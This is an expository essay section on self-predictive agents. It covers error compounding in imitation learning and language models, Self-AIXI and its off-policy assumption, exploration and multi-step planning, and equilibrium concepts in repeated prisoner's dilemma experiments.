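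Few imitators can exactly represent the behaviour they imitate, however. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that when they can't, predicting one step at a time can again produce errors that grow with the length of the sequence. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026) gives a case in which this happens even with unlimited data. In that case, one available setting would make the imitator nearly right overall but badly wrong in one rare situation. Training adds up the penalty over every step, and the penalty from the rare situation is large enough that training selects another setting, which is much worse overall.

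How bad this looks depends on how error is measured. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) uses a measure that penalises rare but severe mistakes in the same way as the training does. By that measure, the extra error from having an imperfect set of models to choose from doesn't grow with length. The two results are compatible because they use different measures of the same imitator's error.

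In tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, errors can be much worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a small error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in some tasks that appear harmless. But accumulated error isn't always the main problem. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) examines why robots that imitate people often do better if they carry out several movements before looking again. In a simulated furniture-assembly task, more examples or human corrections made little difference to how long the robots should go without looking. Letting them remember more past events did make a difference, in this task and in others. The human demonstrators had been acting on earlier events that the robots couldn't see.

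Language models add another source of error, because everything they write becomes part of what they read before they continue. At a constant accuracy of 99% per step, a model would have an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it would have the same chance of completing about 693. But the models that Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* became less accurate as they went along.

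Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. To find out why accuracy fell, they replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes a history contained, the less accurate the models were on the hundredth turn. Larger models were more accurate than smaller ones after long, error-free histories, but histories full of mistakes still lowered their accuracy.

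Models that reason at length before they answer were the exception. Their accuracy on the hundredth turn stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Deleting the earlier history also helped models that didn't reason first. In both cases, the model seems to have avoided the problem by relying less on its earlier answers.

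Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, found a clear case of a model following its own record. A small model, with its reasoning mode switched off, processed a list of records and numbered each one. Without interference, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one of the numbers in its history. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When it was reminded of the true count before each new record, it returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

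The model's count was consistent with its previous answers both before and after the change, so checking for consistency couldn't reveal the error. The correction had to come from a source that had the true count. Serval cautions that counting is a trivial task and that the experiment doesn't show what happens inside the model.

Developers now often provide outside correction during training through on-policy distillation. A smaller "student" model writes its own answers, and at each step a stronger "teacher" model indicates what it would likely have written. This resembles DAgger, with a teacher model in place of the human expert. According to *CoRD* (2026), developers use on-policy distillation to train production models.

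Recent results suggest that the student doesn't always need to keep producing new answers. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) finds that a single batch of answers, written by the student before training begins, often works better than a constantly updated one. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) finds that training on the teacher's answers can work just as well if the developers tune it carefully. All of these methods use a teacher, so none relies only on the student's record of its own behaviour to guide what it should do.

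Even with a teacher, the student is corrected only in the situations that appear in its training. *CoRD* examined situations that the teacher reaches but the student usually doesn't. At the start, the student's predictions there were 1.5 to 2.4 times as far from the teacher's as in situations the student reached by itself. On-policy distillation left most of this gap, so *CoRD* proposes having the student practise on answers that lean towards what the teacher would write. An agent can also predict its own behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about actions it never takes. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) notes this of agents that learn from interacting with one another.

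## Does one step of choice repair the rule?

Unlike a follower, the one-step improver compares payoffs before each action. When it chooses between the two buttons only once, this comparison is enough to get the 10. Over a longer sequence, it still relies on forecasts of its own later actions, and a bad forecast can lead it to choose badly now.

### Self-AIXI

The best-studied one-step improver is Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues introduced in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). It is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI has a prior over environments, and at every step it searches all possible future courses of action for the one with the highest expected reward. No computer could carry out this search, but theorists use AIXI as a standard for measuring other agents.

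Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture of environments but replaces the search with a self-model, which is a mixture of the policies the agent might be following. The agent updates the weights of the environments from its observations and the weights of the policies from its own actions.

Suppose an agent with history h takes action a and then follows policy π in environment ν. Let V(π, ν, h, a) be its expected reward, with later rewards counting for less. Let ω and w be the agent's current probabilities for policies and environments. Self-AIXI values action a at

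Q(h, a) = Σ ω(π | h, a) × w(ν | h) × V(π, ν, h, a),

where the sum covers every pair of a policy and an environment. It then takes the action with the highest Q. It optimises only this one action and predicts the rest of its behaviour.

The idea comes from game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero. These programs search ahead from the current position and train a neural network to predict which move the search will choose, so that later searches start from a better guess. Catt and colleagues wanted to explain in theory why this works. They also compared rough, computable versions of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five environments. The Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in the other two.

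### How small improvements could add up

Suppose a quiz has three rounds. The agent can leave with a reward of 0.9 in round one or 0.7 in round two, or it can continue. In round three, it presses one of two buttons, which give rewards of 1 and 0. The best policy is to continue twice and press the button that gives 1. At first, the self-model assigns equal probability to both options in every round. The agent practises by starting in a round chosen at random.

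In round three, the agent presses the right button immediately, because it has no later actions to predict. In round two, it expects to press the right button only half the time, so continuing looks worth 0.5 and the agent leaves with 0.7. In round one, continuing looks worth 0.6, so it leaves with 0.9.

With practice, the self-model learns that the agent always presses the right button in round three. The estimated value of continuing from round two then rises to 1, so the agent starts to continue there. Once the self-model predicts a more than two-thirds chance that the agent will continue in round two, the estimated value of continuing from round one exceeds 0.9, and the agent continues there too. It now follows the best policy, although it never planned more than one action at a time.

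Catt and colleagues set out to prove that something similar happens in general. Their main theorem states that, on the histories Self-AIXI generates, the expected difference in value between AIXI's policy and its own shrinks to zero. The argument has three steps:

1. The self-model learns to predict what the agent does.
2. The agent's choices improve on the self-model's forecast by less and less, because the forecast already includes the earlier improvements.
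3. A policy that no single change of action can improve is already the best policy.

The difficulty is in moving from step 2 to step 3. Step 2 concerns the histories the agent produces, but step 3 requires that no single change would help in any history, including those the agent avoids. In the quiz, random starts took the agent into every round. Without them, it would always have left in round one and never learned how it would behave in later rounds.

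### What the proof takes for granted

The theorem assumes that the self-model gives some probability to the agent's actual policy, which is a grain-of-truth condition. This condition is hard to meet because the agent computes its policy from its self-model, so the self-model must include a policy that depends on the self-model. If the self-model is a mixture of all computable policies, an agent that uses it isn't computable, so the agent's policy isn't in the mixture.

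Catt and colleagues listed this assumption as a limitation of their work and gave no class of policies that satisfies it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* supplies one, the policies that a program can carry out using a reflective oracle, which is the partly random forecaster of programs described earlier. Self-AIXI belongs to this class if it can break ties at random. The paper also extends the result to environments that use the same oracle.

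The other assumption concerns off-path behaviour. Catt and colleagues call a policy that satisfies it "sensible off-policy", and later writers also call it "reasonable off-policy". The assumption limits the gap between the best value the agent could achieve, according to its beliefs about the environment, and the value of following its self-model. The largest average gap after any action must be at most 1 + α times the average gap after the action the agent chooses, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ. The discount factor γ is the number by which the agent multiplies the value of a reward for each step it has to wait.

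The factor must be below about 1.11 if γ is 0.9, and below about 1.01 if γ is 0.99. So the more an agent cares about the future, the less the condition allows its self-model to perform worse off-path than on-path.

Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in some exotic cases. Wyeth objects in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025) that the condition is inscrutable and essentially assumes what the proof is meant to show.

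### Sink or swim

Wyeth supports the objection with an example suggested by a forum user called Diffractor. An agent on an island wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose the agent gets 0.5 for staying, 1 for jumping in and swimming across, and 0 for jumping in and sinking.

The best policy is to jump in and swim, which gives a payoff of 1. Once in the water, the agent would choose to swim, because not swimming gives 0. But suppose its self-model assigns only a 0.3 probability to swimming after a jump. The agent then values jumping at 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, so it stays on the island and gets 0.5.

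If the same choice comes up the next day, the agent makes the same calculation and stays again, as its self-model predicts. Its record shows only that it stays, which gives no evidence about what it would do in the water, so the false forecast of 0.3 can remain unchanged for ever.

The example also violates the off-policy condition. After staying, the agent has nothing left to decide that day, so the gap is 0. After jumping, the best value is 1 and the self-model's value is 0.3, so the gap is 0.7, which no multiple of 0 can reach. An agent that keeps coming to crossings like this one, far enough apart that the next barely affects the current values, will keep violating the condition no matter how long it learns. To satisfy the condition, the agent would already have to know that it would swim if it jumped.

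*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* notes that nobody had shown the condition to hold for any combination of policies and environments. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) report that it fails for mixtures based on a Solomonoff prior, which gives more probability to simpler programs. This is a serious problem for the original conjecture, because AIXI uses this kind of prior.

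One step of choice therefore only partly repairs the rule. Once in the water, the one-step improver would always save itself, whereas a follower would sink if that were the forecast. But the improver's forecast can still keep it from ever jumping in.

### Would it help to trust oneself?

The agent on the island doubts that it will act sensibly later, so Wyeth looked for a theorem about agents without this doubt. His agent, called self-reflective AIXI, also plans one step ahead, but it has a single probability distribution over both its actions and its observations. The theorem states that in a deterministic environment, the agent's policy is nearly the best one if the agent is sufficiently confident that it is in that environment and will keep choosing by one-step improvement. This wouldn't require the agent to believe that its policy was good.

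Wyeth has since added a notice that the theorem is broken. The proof assumes that the agent's estimate of each action is based on making the best choices afterwards. But the estimates can be too low for actions that the agent wouldn't take. Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

Self-trust can fail in a version of sink or swim. Suppose one-step improvement leads the agent to stay, and the agent is 99 per cent sure that it chooses this way. It gives the remaining 1 per cent to being a different sort of agent, one that jumps in and sinks.

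The agent values jumping by predicting what it would do next, given that it had jumped. A one-step improver would have stayed, so a jump would prove that the agent isn't one. That leaves only the 1 per cent hypothesis, under which the agent sinks. Jumping therefore looks worth 0, and the agent stays, as it expected. It would stay even if it were 99.9999 per cent sure that it was a one-step improver.

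Suppose instead that one-step improvement selects jumping. A jump then fits the 99 per cent hypothesis, under which the agent goes on to swim, so jumping looks worth 0.99 and the agent jumps. Both outcomes are consistent, and the agent's confidence in its method doesn't guarantee the better one. As with the follower, how well the agent does depends on which consistent answer is chosen. Wyeth suggests that a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle might repair the theorem. An oracle that always settled on the better outcome would help here.

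The example depends on updating the self-model on the action under consideration, which is why the formula for Q contains ω(π | h, a). Catt and colleagues printed ω(π | h) instead, the probability of each policy before that action. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* treats this as a slip, because the rest of their paper requires the update. With the printed equation, the agent would value jumping at 0.99 even if it expected to stay, because it would still believe it was a sensible agent. This resembles causal decision theory, in which an agent doesn't treat its choice as evidence. But the printed equation wouldn't help an agent that gave 70 per cent of its confidence to policies that stay on the island and would sink in the water, because that agent would still value jumping at only 0.3.

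### When distrust is right

An obvious remedy is to build the agent to assume it will carry out its plans, as AIXI does. AIXI would plan to jump and then swim, value that plan at 1, and jump. Wyeth applies Levi's slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction", to AIXI.

But some agents can't count on carrying out their plans. In an example that Wyeth credits to Samuel Alexander, a robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. An agent like AIXI would never learn to avoid these rooms, because it plans its actions instead of predicting them. After every accident, it would go back in with a plan to behave properly.

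Suppose a robot gets a reward of 0.5 for staying out of a room, 1 for going in and cleaning it, and 0 for going in and malfunctioning. It malfunctions on 70 per cent of its visits. A one-step improver that has learned this from its record values going in at 0.3, so it stays out. A planner that assumes it will clean the room values going in at 1, so it keeps going in and averages 0.3.

The numbers are the same as on the island. Both agents give themselves a 0.3 chance of acting well, and both stay where they are. The robot is right to stay and the swimmer is wrong because they would act differently if they went ahead, but an agent that never goes ahead can't observe what it would do. The robot can learn from its accidents, while the swimmer has only its prior. White's caller, who expects to be cruel on the phone, raises the same problem, since she may be relying on an old record or an untested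 suspicion.

Wyeth sees an inherent trade-off. Planning ahead would protect the swimmer from needless doubt, but it would stop the robot from reasoning about its own malfunctions. An agent that predicts its later actions can learn that it isn't always in control, but it may also come to believe this wrongly.

Wyeth also describes a setting in which the one-step agent does well. Suppose there is always some chance that a fault will make the agent take any of the actions it didn't choose. The agent then sees the results of those actions too, and its estimates for all of them become accurate. A swimmer whose faults sometimes tipped it into the water, for example, would soon learn that it could swim. In the long run, the agent picks an action that is nearly the best, given how the faults affect its later behaviour. Wyeth admits that this assumption provides exploration without the agent having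 to choose it.

Self-reflective AIXI has more trouble with other faults. If a fault always swaps two actions, the agent chooses the action it wants and gets the other one. Wyeth's earlier "hardened" AIXI works out which actions it really took and can adjust for such a swap, but self-reflective AIXI has no such correction.

### Exploring for ever

If an agent can learn about its own behaviour from faults, a designer can add some on purpose. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) propose a version of Self-AIXI that usually takes the action with the highest Q but, with a small fixed probability, picks one at random, a method called ε-greedy exploration. They show that, without the off-policy condition, this agent eventually comes within a fixed distance of the best possible value.

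The proof works because exploration gives every short detour some chance of being taken. Suppose there are two actions and the agent explores 2 per cent of the time. It then takes each action with a probability of at least 0.01 in every situation, so any given detour of five actions has a probability of at least 0.01 to the fifth power, or one in ten billion. Because this isn't zero, the self-model can't stay wrong about the detour for ever, but it may take a very long time to become accurate. To guarantee a given accuracy on the detour, the proof requires predictions of ordinary behaviour that are about ten billion times as accurate.

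On the island, the agent soon corrects its choice. Suppose it faces the crossing every day, and a lifeguard rescues it whenever it sinks, so that it loses only that day's payoff. Its self-model counts past behaviour, starting from three imagined swims and seven imagined sinkings, which gives the forecast of 0.3. After five real swims, the count is eight to seven and jumping looks worth 0.53, so the agent starts to jump on purpose. With 2 per cent exploration, it jumps by chance about one day in a hundred, so it needs about 500 days for five swims.

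The agent never stops exploring, so it keeps losing some payoff even after it knows that it can swim. It stays behind one day in a hundred and sinks on one jump in a hundred, which gives it an average payoff of about 0.985, compared with 1 for the best policy. If it explored a tenth as often, it would lose only about 0.0015 a day, but it would take about 5,000 days to start jumping on purpose.

Because of this loss, the theorem guarantees only that the agent will be nearly optimal, and the shortfall depends on how often it explores. Kim and Lee give explicit figures for another agent in the paper, AIQI, which explores in the same way but predicts its total future reward directly, with no model of its environment or its policy. For AIQI to come within 0.1 of the best value with a discount factor of 0.99, their theorem requires it to explore no more than once in 10,000 steps. Both agents still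 need a grain of truth, which reflective oracles can again supply.

Without the lifeguard, an agent that sinks on one jump in a hundred will drown after about a hundred crossings on average. Its death doesn't violate the theorem, which compares the agent's prospects with the best that any policy could achieve from the same point. Once the agent has drowned, no policy can improve its prospects. Catt and colleagues aimed for a weaker form of convergence partly because agents that meet certain stronger standards of long-run optimality are certain to die.

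Exploration has an advantage over trusting oneself. The swimmer would learn that it swims, and the robot would learn that it malfunctions, so each would end up with the right policy apart from occasional experiments. But the robot would still sometimes enter radioactive rooms, even after learning that it malfunctions.

### Looking further ahead

Another repair is to plan more than one step ahead. Meulemans and colleagues study a family of agents that do this, which they call embedded Bayesian agents. Each of such an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself. In every round, the agent chooses an action, observes the result, and uses both to update its beliefs about which universe it is in.

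Unlike Self-AIXI, such an agent can therefore treat its own actions as evidence about its surroundings. If it sees itself cooperate, it may conclude that others built like it will cooperate too. Wyeth finds that this difference is smaller than it looks with reflective oracles, because each kind of prior gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it. So enough evidence can lead either agent towards the other's view of itself.

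An embedded agent that looks k steps ahead chooses the best k actions and uses its self-model to predict the rest. Setting k = 2 solves the swimmer's problem, because the agent considers jumping and then swimming, sees that this has a value of 1, and jumps.

A longer crossing brings the problem back. Suppose the agent has to make ten strokes, and before each one it can either swim on or give up. If it gives up, it sinks. Each time, the self-model assigns a probability of 0.9 to swimming on.

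| Steps the agent plans | Strokes left to the self-model | Value of jumping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.53 |

Staying yields 0.5, so the agent jumps only if it plans at least five steps. If the crossing took 20 strokes, the agent would have to plan at least 15 steps. For any fixed number of planned steps, the agent stays on the island if the crossing is long enough.

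Meulemans and colleagues explain why planning a fixed number of steps, k, might still be enough in favourable cases. At first, the agent plans k steps and predicts unplanned behaviour after that. As the self-model learns from the agent's actions, it comes to predict behaviour that results from planning k steps. Planning k steps on top of that forecast amounts to planning 2k steps, and the process can continue. The same thing happened one round at a time in the quiz. But the agent must visit the situations in which it would plan well, so their theorem for a fixed k needs an off-policy condition like the one for Self-AIXI.

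They avoid the condition by letting k grow without limit as the agent gets older. Such an agent eventually plans far enough ahead for any crossing, and they prove that its policy comes arbitrarily close to the best one, judged by its own beliefs. But this brings back the planning that Self-AIXI was supposed to replace. With two actions, the agent must consider 32 sequences of actions to look five steps ahead, and about a million billion to look 50 steps ahead. The agent also assumes that it controls the steps it plans, so it increasingly makes the robot's mistake as k grows.

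Even unlimited planning corrects only the agent's mistakes about itself. Suppose the swimmer trusts itself completely but believes the water is full of sharks. It stays on the island and never finds out that there are none. Meulemans and colleagues call such beliefs dogmatic, and AIXI can have them too. A Bayesian agent explores when it expects the information to be worth the risk, but it won't expect this if it is convinced that a deviation would be catastrophic.

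### Reweighting the self-model

An agent can also let payoffs adjust its self-model's probabilities without always taking the action that looks best. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* introduces a method of this kind called Predictive Policy Improvement. If p(a | h) is the self-model's probability for action a after history h, the agent takes a with probability

p(a | h) × exp(βQ(h, a)) / Z,

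where Z is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. As before, Q assumes that later actions follow the self-model. The agent plays some games this way, retrains its self-model on the results, and repeats the process.

The number β sets how much the payoffs matter. When β is 0, the agent is a follower and draws its action directly from the self-model. As β increases, it behaves more like a one-step improver, except that it never takes an action that has zero probability under the self-model. The formula gives the best trade-off between a higher Q and a penalty for departing from the self-model, and a smaller β means a larger penalty.

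In the two-button game, each round of retraining multiplies the odds of pressing R by exp(9β). If β is 0.1, a forecast of 0.5 for R rises to 0.71, then 0.86, then 0.94, but a forecast of exactly 0 stays at 0.

The method can also get the swimmer off the island. Suppose the self-model initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to jumping and 0.3 to swimming after a jump. Let β be 1, and suppose the self-model learns the agent's latest behaviour exactly in each round of retraining.

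| Rounds of retraining | Chance of jumping | Chance of swimming after a jump | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.97 | nearly 1 | 0.98 |

At first the agent jumps less often, because it expects to sink. But it still jumps in almost half its attempts, and swimming has the higher payoff in the water. Once the self-model has learned this, jumping looks better than staying and becomes more common. A strict one-step improver with the same starting beliefs would never have jumped.

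The agent sinks many times while it learns, so the method suits training in which failures do little harm. The method also depends on the agent starting with a reasonable chance of jumping. If that chance were one in a million, the agent would need millions of attempts to gather any evidence about the water, and a self-model trained on fewer attempts would probably learn nothing about it.

### An experiment with the prisoner's dilemma

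*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* tests Predictive Policy Improvement in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each of 100 rounds, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. In a single round, a player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, but two players who always defect get nothing.

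The agent's self-model was a small neural network that predicted actions, observations and rewards, so it also served as a model of the opponent. The network first trained on 200,000 games between simple players. Each player had five fixed, randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

The agents then went through 30 phases. In each phase they played 20,000 new games, and the researchers retrained the network from scratch on all the games so far. Half of an agent's games were against another learning agent and half were against simple players, and the agent did not know which kind it was facing. Before each move, it used its network to simulate the next 15 rounds, then reweighted its options with β set to 0.01.

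Because β is so small, each decision stays close to the self-model. The total payoff over fifteen rounds lies between −15 and 30, so reweighting can multiply the odds of cooperating by at most about 1.6. Any large change in behaviour has to build up over many decisions and phases.

In ten runs with different random starting points, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. The researchers then tested two variations of the training. In one, the agents played only against other learning agents, and the initial training used random moves in place of the simple players' games. In the other, the agents received a description of their opponent at the start of every game. Both variations ended in mutual defection.

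The researchers attribute the difference to what the agents had to learn. An agent that meets many unidentified opponents has to work out how each one behaves and adapt during the game. Another player can exploit this by making cooperation the agent's best response, even on unfair terms. When two agents try to exploit each other in this way, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

The researchers tested these steps separately. An agent trained only against simple players learned to adapt to each one within a game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, earning about 0.9 a round while the frozen agent earned less. When two extorting agents trained against each other, both became more cooperative.

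The cooperation doesn't seem to depend on self-prediction. The researchers ran the same experiments with A2C, a standard learning method that adjusts behaviour directly in response to rewards and has no self-model. In the mixed group, the A2C agents also learned to cooperate. In the separate tests, they were better at exploiting a frozen opponent trained by their own method, earning about 1.25 a round. They were less stable afterwards, though. Pairs of extorting A2C agents moved towards cooperation at first, but in some of the five runs they later went back to defecting.

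The agents that ended in defection reweighted their self-models by payoff and retrained on their own games, as the successful version did. They still settled on a policy that yields 0 a round, when mutual cooperation would have yielded 1. Each agent was improving its own choices given what it expected the other to do, and neither could gain by being the only one to cooperate.

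## How does following a forecast fare in equilibrium analysis?

Game theorists call a pattern of behaviour a Nash equilibrium if no player could gain by changing only its own strategy. An agent that follows forecasts of its own behaviour passes this test when the forecasts are good, but not when they are bad. It fails stricter tests whatever the forecast. It passes looser tests, meant for players who learn from experience, even if it always receives a bad forecast.

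### The forecaster as a player

The two-button game can include the forecaster as a second player. It announces L or R, and earns 1 if the agent presses the announced button and 0 if not. The agent hears the announcement before it presses, so its strategy specifies which button to press after each announcement, which gives four possible strategies. The table gives the agent's payoff first and the forecaster's second.

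| Agent's strategy | Forecaster announces L | Forecaster announces R |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecast | 1, 1 | 10, 1 |
| Always press R | 10, 0 | 10, 1 |
| Always press L | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Do the opposite | 10, 0 | 1, 0 |

"Announce R, follow" is a Nash equilibrium, because both players get the most they can. "Announce L, follow" isn't, because the agent could switch to always pressing R and get 10 instead of 1.

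But the agent has no good reason to prefer following even in the first case. Always pressing R never does worse than following and does better if the forecaster announces L, so it weakly dominates following. If the forecaster announces L with probability e, the follower averages 10 − 9e, which is 9e less than it would get by always pressing R. If one announcement in a hundred is L, the difference is 0.09 per game.

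Two refinements of Nash equilibrium by the economist Reinhard Selten rule out following because of this weakness. Subgame perfection requires a strategy to be optimal in every situation the game could reach, including situations the players' strategies never lead to. An agent that hears L still does better by pressing R, so following fails. Like Jeffrey's ratifiability test, this test compares payoffs when the forecast is L. Trembling-hand perfection requires a strategy to remain optimal when every player has a small chance of making a mistake. If the forecaster announces L by mistake with any positive probability e, the follower loses 9e, so following fails again. The only equilibrium that passes both tests is the one in which the forecaster announces R and the agent would press R whatever it heard.

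To an observer, this equilibrium looks the same as "announce R, follow", since in both the forecaster announces R and the agent presses R, but the forecaster's incentives differ. If the agent follows, the forecaster is indifferent between announcements, so a tiny bribe would make it announce L. If the agent always presses R, the forecaster gets 1 for announcing R and 0 for announcing L, so the bribe would have to exceed 1.

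Even occasional disobedience helps, because it gives the forecaster a reason to announce R. If the agent ignores one in ten announcements of L, the forecaster earns 0.9 on average by announcing L and 1 by announcing R.

### A bad forecast that nothing contradicts

The agent can reject a forecast of L only if it knows the payoff from R. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines a looser kind of equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the other players. Those beliefs are correct on the path of play but may be false about situations that play never reaches. However often the players repeat the game, they see nothing that contradicts their beliefs.

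Such beliefs can be ordinary. A commuter drives the ring road every day because she thinks it takes 40 minutes and the road through town takes 50. The ring road does take 40 minutes, so each journey confirms what she expected. The road through town takes 30, but she never drives it, so she doesn't find out.

In Fudenberg and Levine's definition, the false beliefs are about other players. The button example fits this definition if we add an operator who puts money behind the buttons after the forecaster's announcement. The operator always puts 1 behind L and 10 behind R, but the agent thinks there is never anything behind R. When the forecaster announces L, the agent presses L and gets 1, as it expected, and the forecast is correct. "Announce L, press L" is therefore self-confirming, although it isn't a Nash equilibrium.

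Another false belief would make following itself a best response. The agent might think that the operator empties whichever button the forecaster didn't announce. It should then press L after hearing L and R after hearing R. A follower never presses the unannounced button, so it never discovers its mistake, even if the forecaster varies its announcements. Similarly, someone who obeys her horoscope every day because she is sure that disobeying it would bring something terrible never finds out that she is wrong.

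Better feedback can remove these equilibria. If the machine showed what both buttons contained after each press, the agent would discover its mistake after the first. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, proves a similar general result, that more informative feedback shrinks the set of actions that can be self-confirming. Formenti's players also suspect that every model they have considered may be wrong, so they choose cautiously.

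Caution can keep an agent pressing L even if it has no false beliefs. Suppose the agent knows only that R pays something between 0 and 10, and it judges each button by its worst case, one of the decision rules Formenti's framework covers. The worst case for R is 0, so the agent presses L and learns nothing about R. An agent that treated all the values as equally likely would expect 5 from R, press it, and find out that it pays 10. Formenti shows that more caution lets more bad habits survive under two further assumptions, one of which is that players observe their own payoffs, but that this does not hold in general.

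Patience works in the other direction. *Rationalizable partition-confirmed equilibrium* (2015) summarises the literature on experimentation that *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* prompted: impatient players have little incentive to try off-path actions, while very patient ones experiment enough to rule out outcomes that aren't Nash equilibria. In the button example, how patient an agent must be to try R depends on the probability q it gives to R paying 10 rather than 0. If q is less than 0.1, trying R once lowers the agent's expected payoff in that round by 1 − 10q, but if R does pay 10, the agent gains 9 in every later round.

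| Agent's probability that R pays 10 | Discount factor above which it tries R |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 0.991 |
| 0 | It never tries R |

*Rationalizable partition-confirmed equilibrium* adds that even very patient players don't necessarily experiment enough to justify backward induction, which finds the best action in every possible situation by working back from the end of the game. "Announce R, follow" is an example. The agent gets 10 every time, but it never hears an announcement of L and can't produce one by experimenting with the buttons. It can therefore go on believing that it should press L if it heard L.

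### Why knowing one's own payoffs matters

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who repeat a game indefinitely and update their beliefs about each other's strategies. If each player's beliefs give some probability to the strategies the others actually use, the players learn to predict future play accurately. If they also know their own payoffs and maximise them, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

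An agent that thinks R pays 0 doesn't know its own payoffs, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem does cover players with false off-path beliefs about each other, who can still end up playing as if in a Nash equilibrium.

The explanation uses a concept from Kalai and Lehrer that Meulemans and colleagues call subjective Nash equilibrium. Each agent's policy is a best response to its own model of its environment, and the model correctly predicts everything the agent will observe. As in a self-confirming equilibrium, the model may be wrong about actions the agent never takes. If the players know their payoffs and see every action, every subjective Nash equilibrium has a Nash equilibrium with exactly the same observable play.

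Suppose Ann cooperates with Bob in every round because she wrongly believes he would punish a single defection for ever. We can replace Bob's strategy with one that would punish her. Because Ann never defects, this makes her belief true without changing anything that anyone sees. The same method doesn't work for a false belief about what a button yields. R yields 10 whatever strategies the players adopt, so no change of strategy can make the agent's belief true, and the agent doesn't press L in any Nash equilibrium.

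Meulemans and colleagues also consider agents that have to learn their rewards from experience and can't see everything the others do. Agents with a grain of truth then converge only to a subjective correlated equilibrium. It is "correlated" because each agent's private history acts like a signal that carries some information about what the others have seen. Their behaviour is no longer guaranteed in general to match an equilibrium in which everyone's beliefs are true.

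### Agents that treat their own choices as evidence

The players in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem treat their own choices as separate from everyone else's, but the embedded agents that Meulemans and colleagues study can treat their own actions as evidence about what similar agents are doing.

Their central concept is the subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own model of the universe and that model is correct on-path. The definition is almost the same as that of a subjective Nash equilibrium, but the two allow different behaviour when copies of the same program play each other.

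Two copies of an agent play one round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. Both are certain that they will both cooperate. To decide whether cooperating is a best response, an agent has to know what would happen if it defected. The ordinary conditional probability is undefined here, because calculating it would mean dividing by the probability of defecting, which is zero.

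Meulemans and colleagues fill the gap with a sequence of less certain beliefs that approach certainty. In their example, the agent assigns a small probability to both players defecting and the rest to both cooperating, and the small probability shrinks towards zero. Throughout the sequence, the agent expects its twin to defect if it defects itself. Defecting is therefore worth 0 and cooperating is worth 1, so cooperation is the best response. Both agents do cooperate, so nothing contradicts this belief.

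Another sequence supports the opposite conclusion. If the small chance is that the agent defects alone, defecting is worth 2, and cooperation is no longer a best response. Both sequences end in the same certainty about what will happen and differ only in what they imply about an action the agent doesn't take.

### How copies can learn to cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium if they repeat a game indefinitely, see every action and know their own rewards. After enough rounds, each agent's predictions are very probably as close to the truth as we like. The proof assumes that each agent looks ahead without limit and chooses a full best response to its model. It also assumes that the model has a grain of truth and gives every action some probability in every situation, so that the agent can always work out what an action would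 be evidence for.

In one of their examples, this can lead to cooperation. Two agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each cares only about the current round. They are identical, but neither knows this at the start. Each gives some probability to the other being a copy of itself and the rest to the other having an independently chosen policy.

With the payoffs above, an agent should cooperate if it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy. Cooperating with a copy yields 1, while defecting yields 0. Against an independent player, cooperating yields 1 less than defecting, whatever that player does.

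Suppose each agent initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to the other being a copy, so both defect. Suppose also that a tenth of independent players always defect against a defector, and that half of the others still defecting stop each round.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Chance that an independent player would have defected every time | Probability that the other is a copy |
|---|---|---|
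| 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

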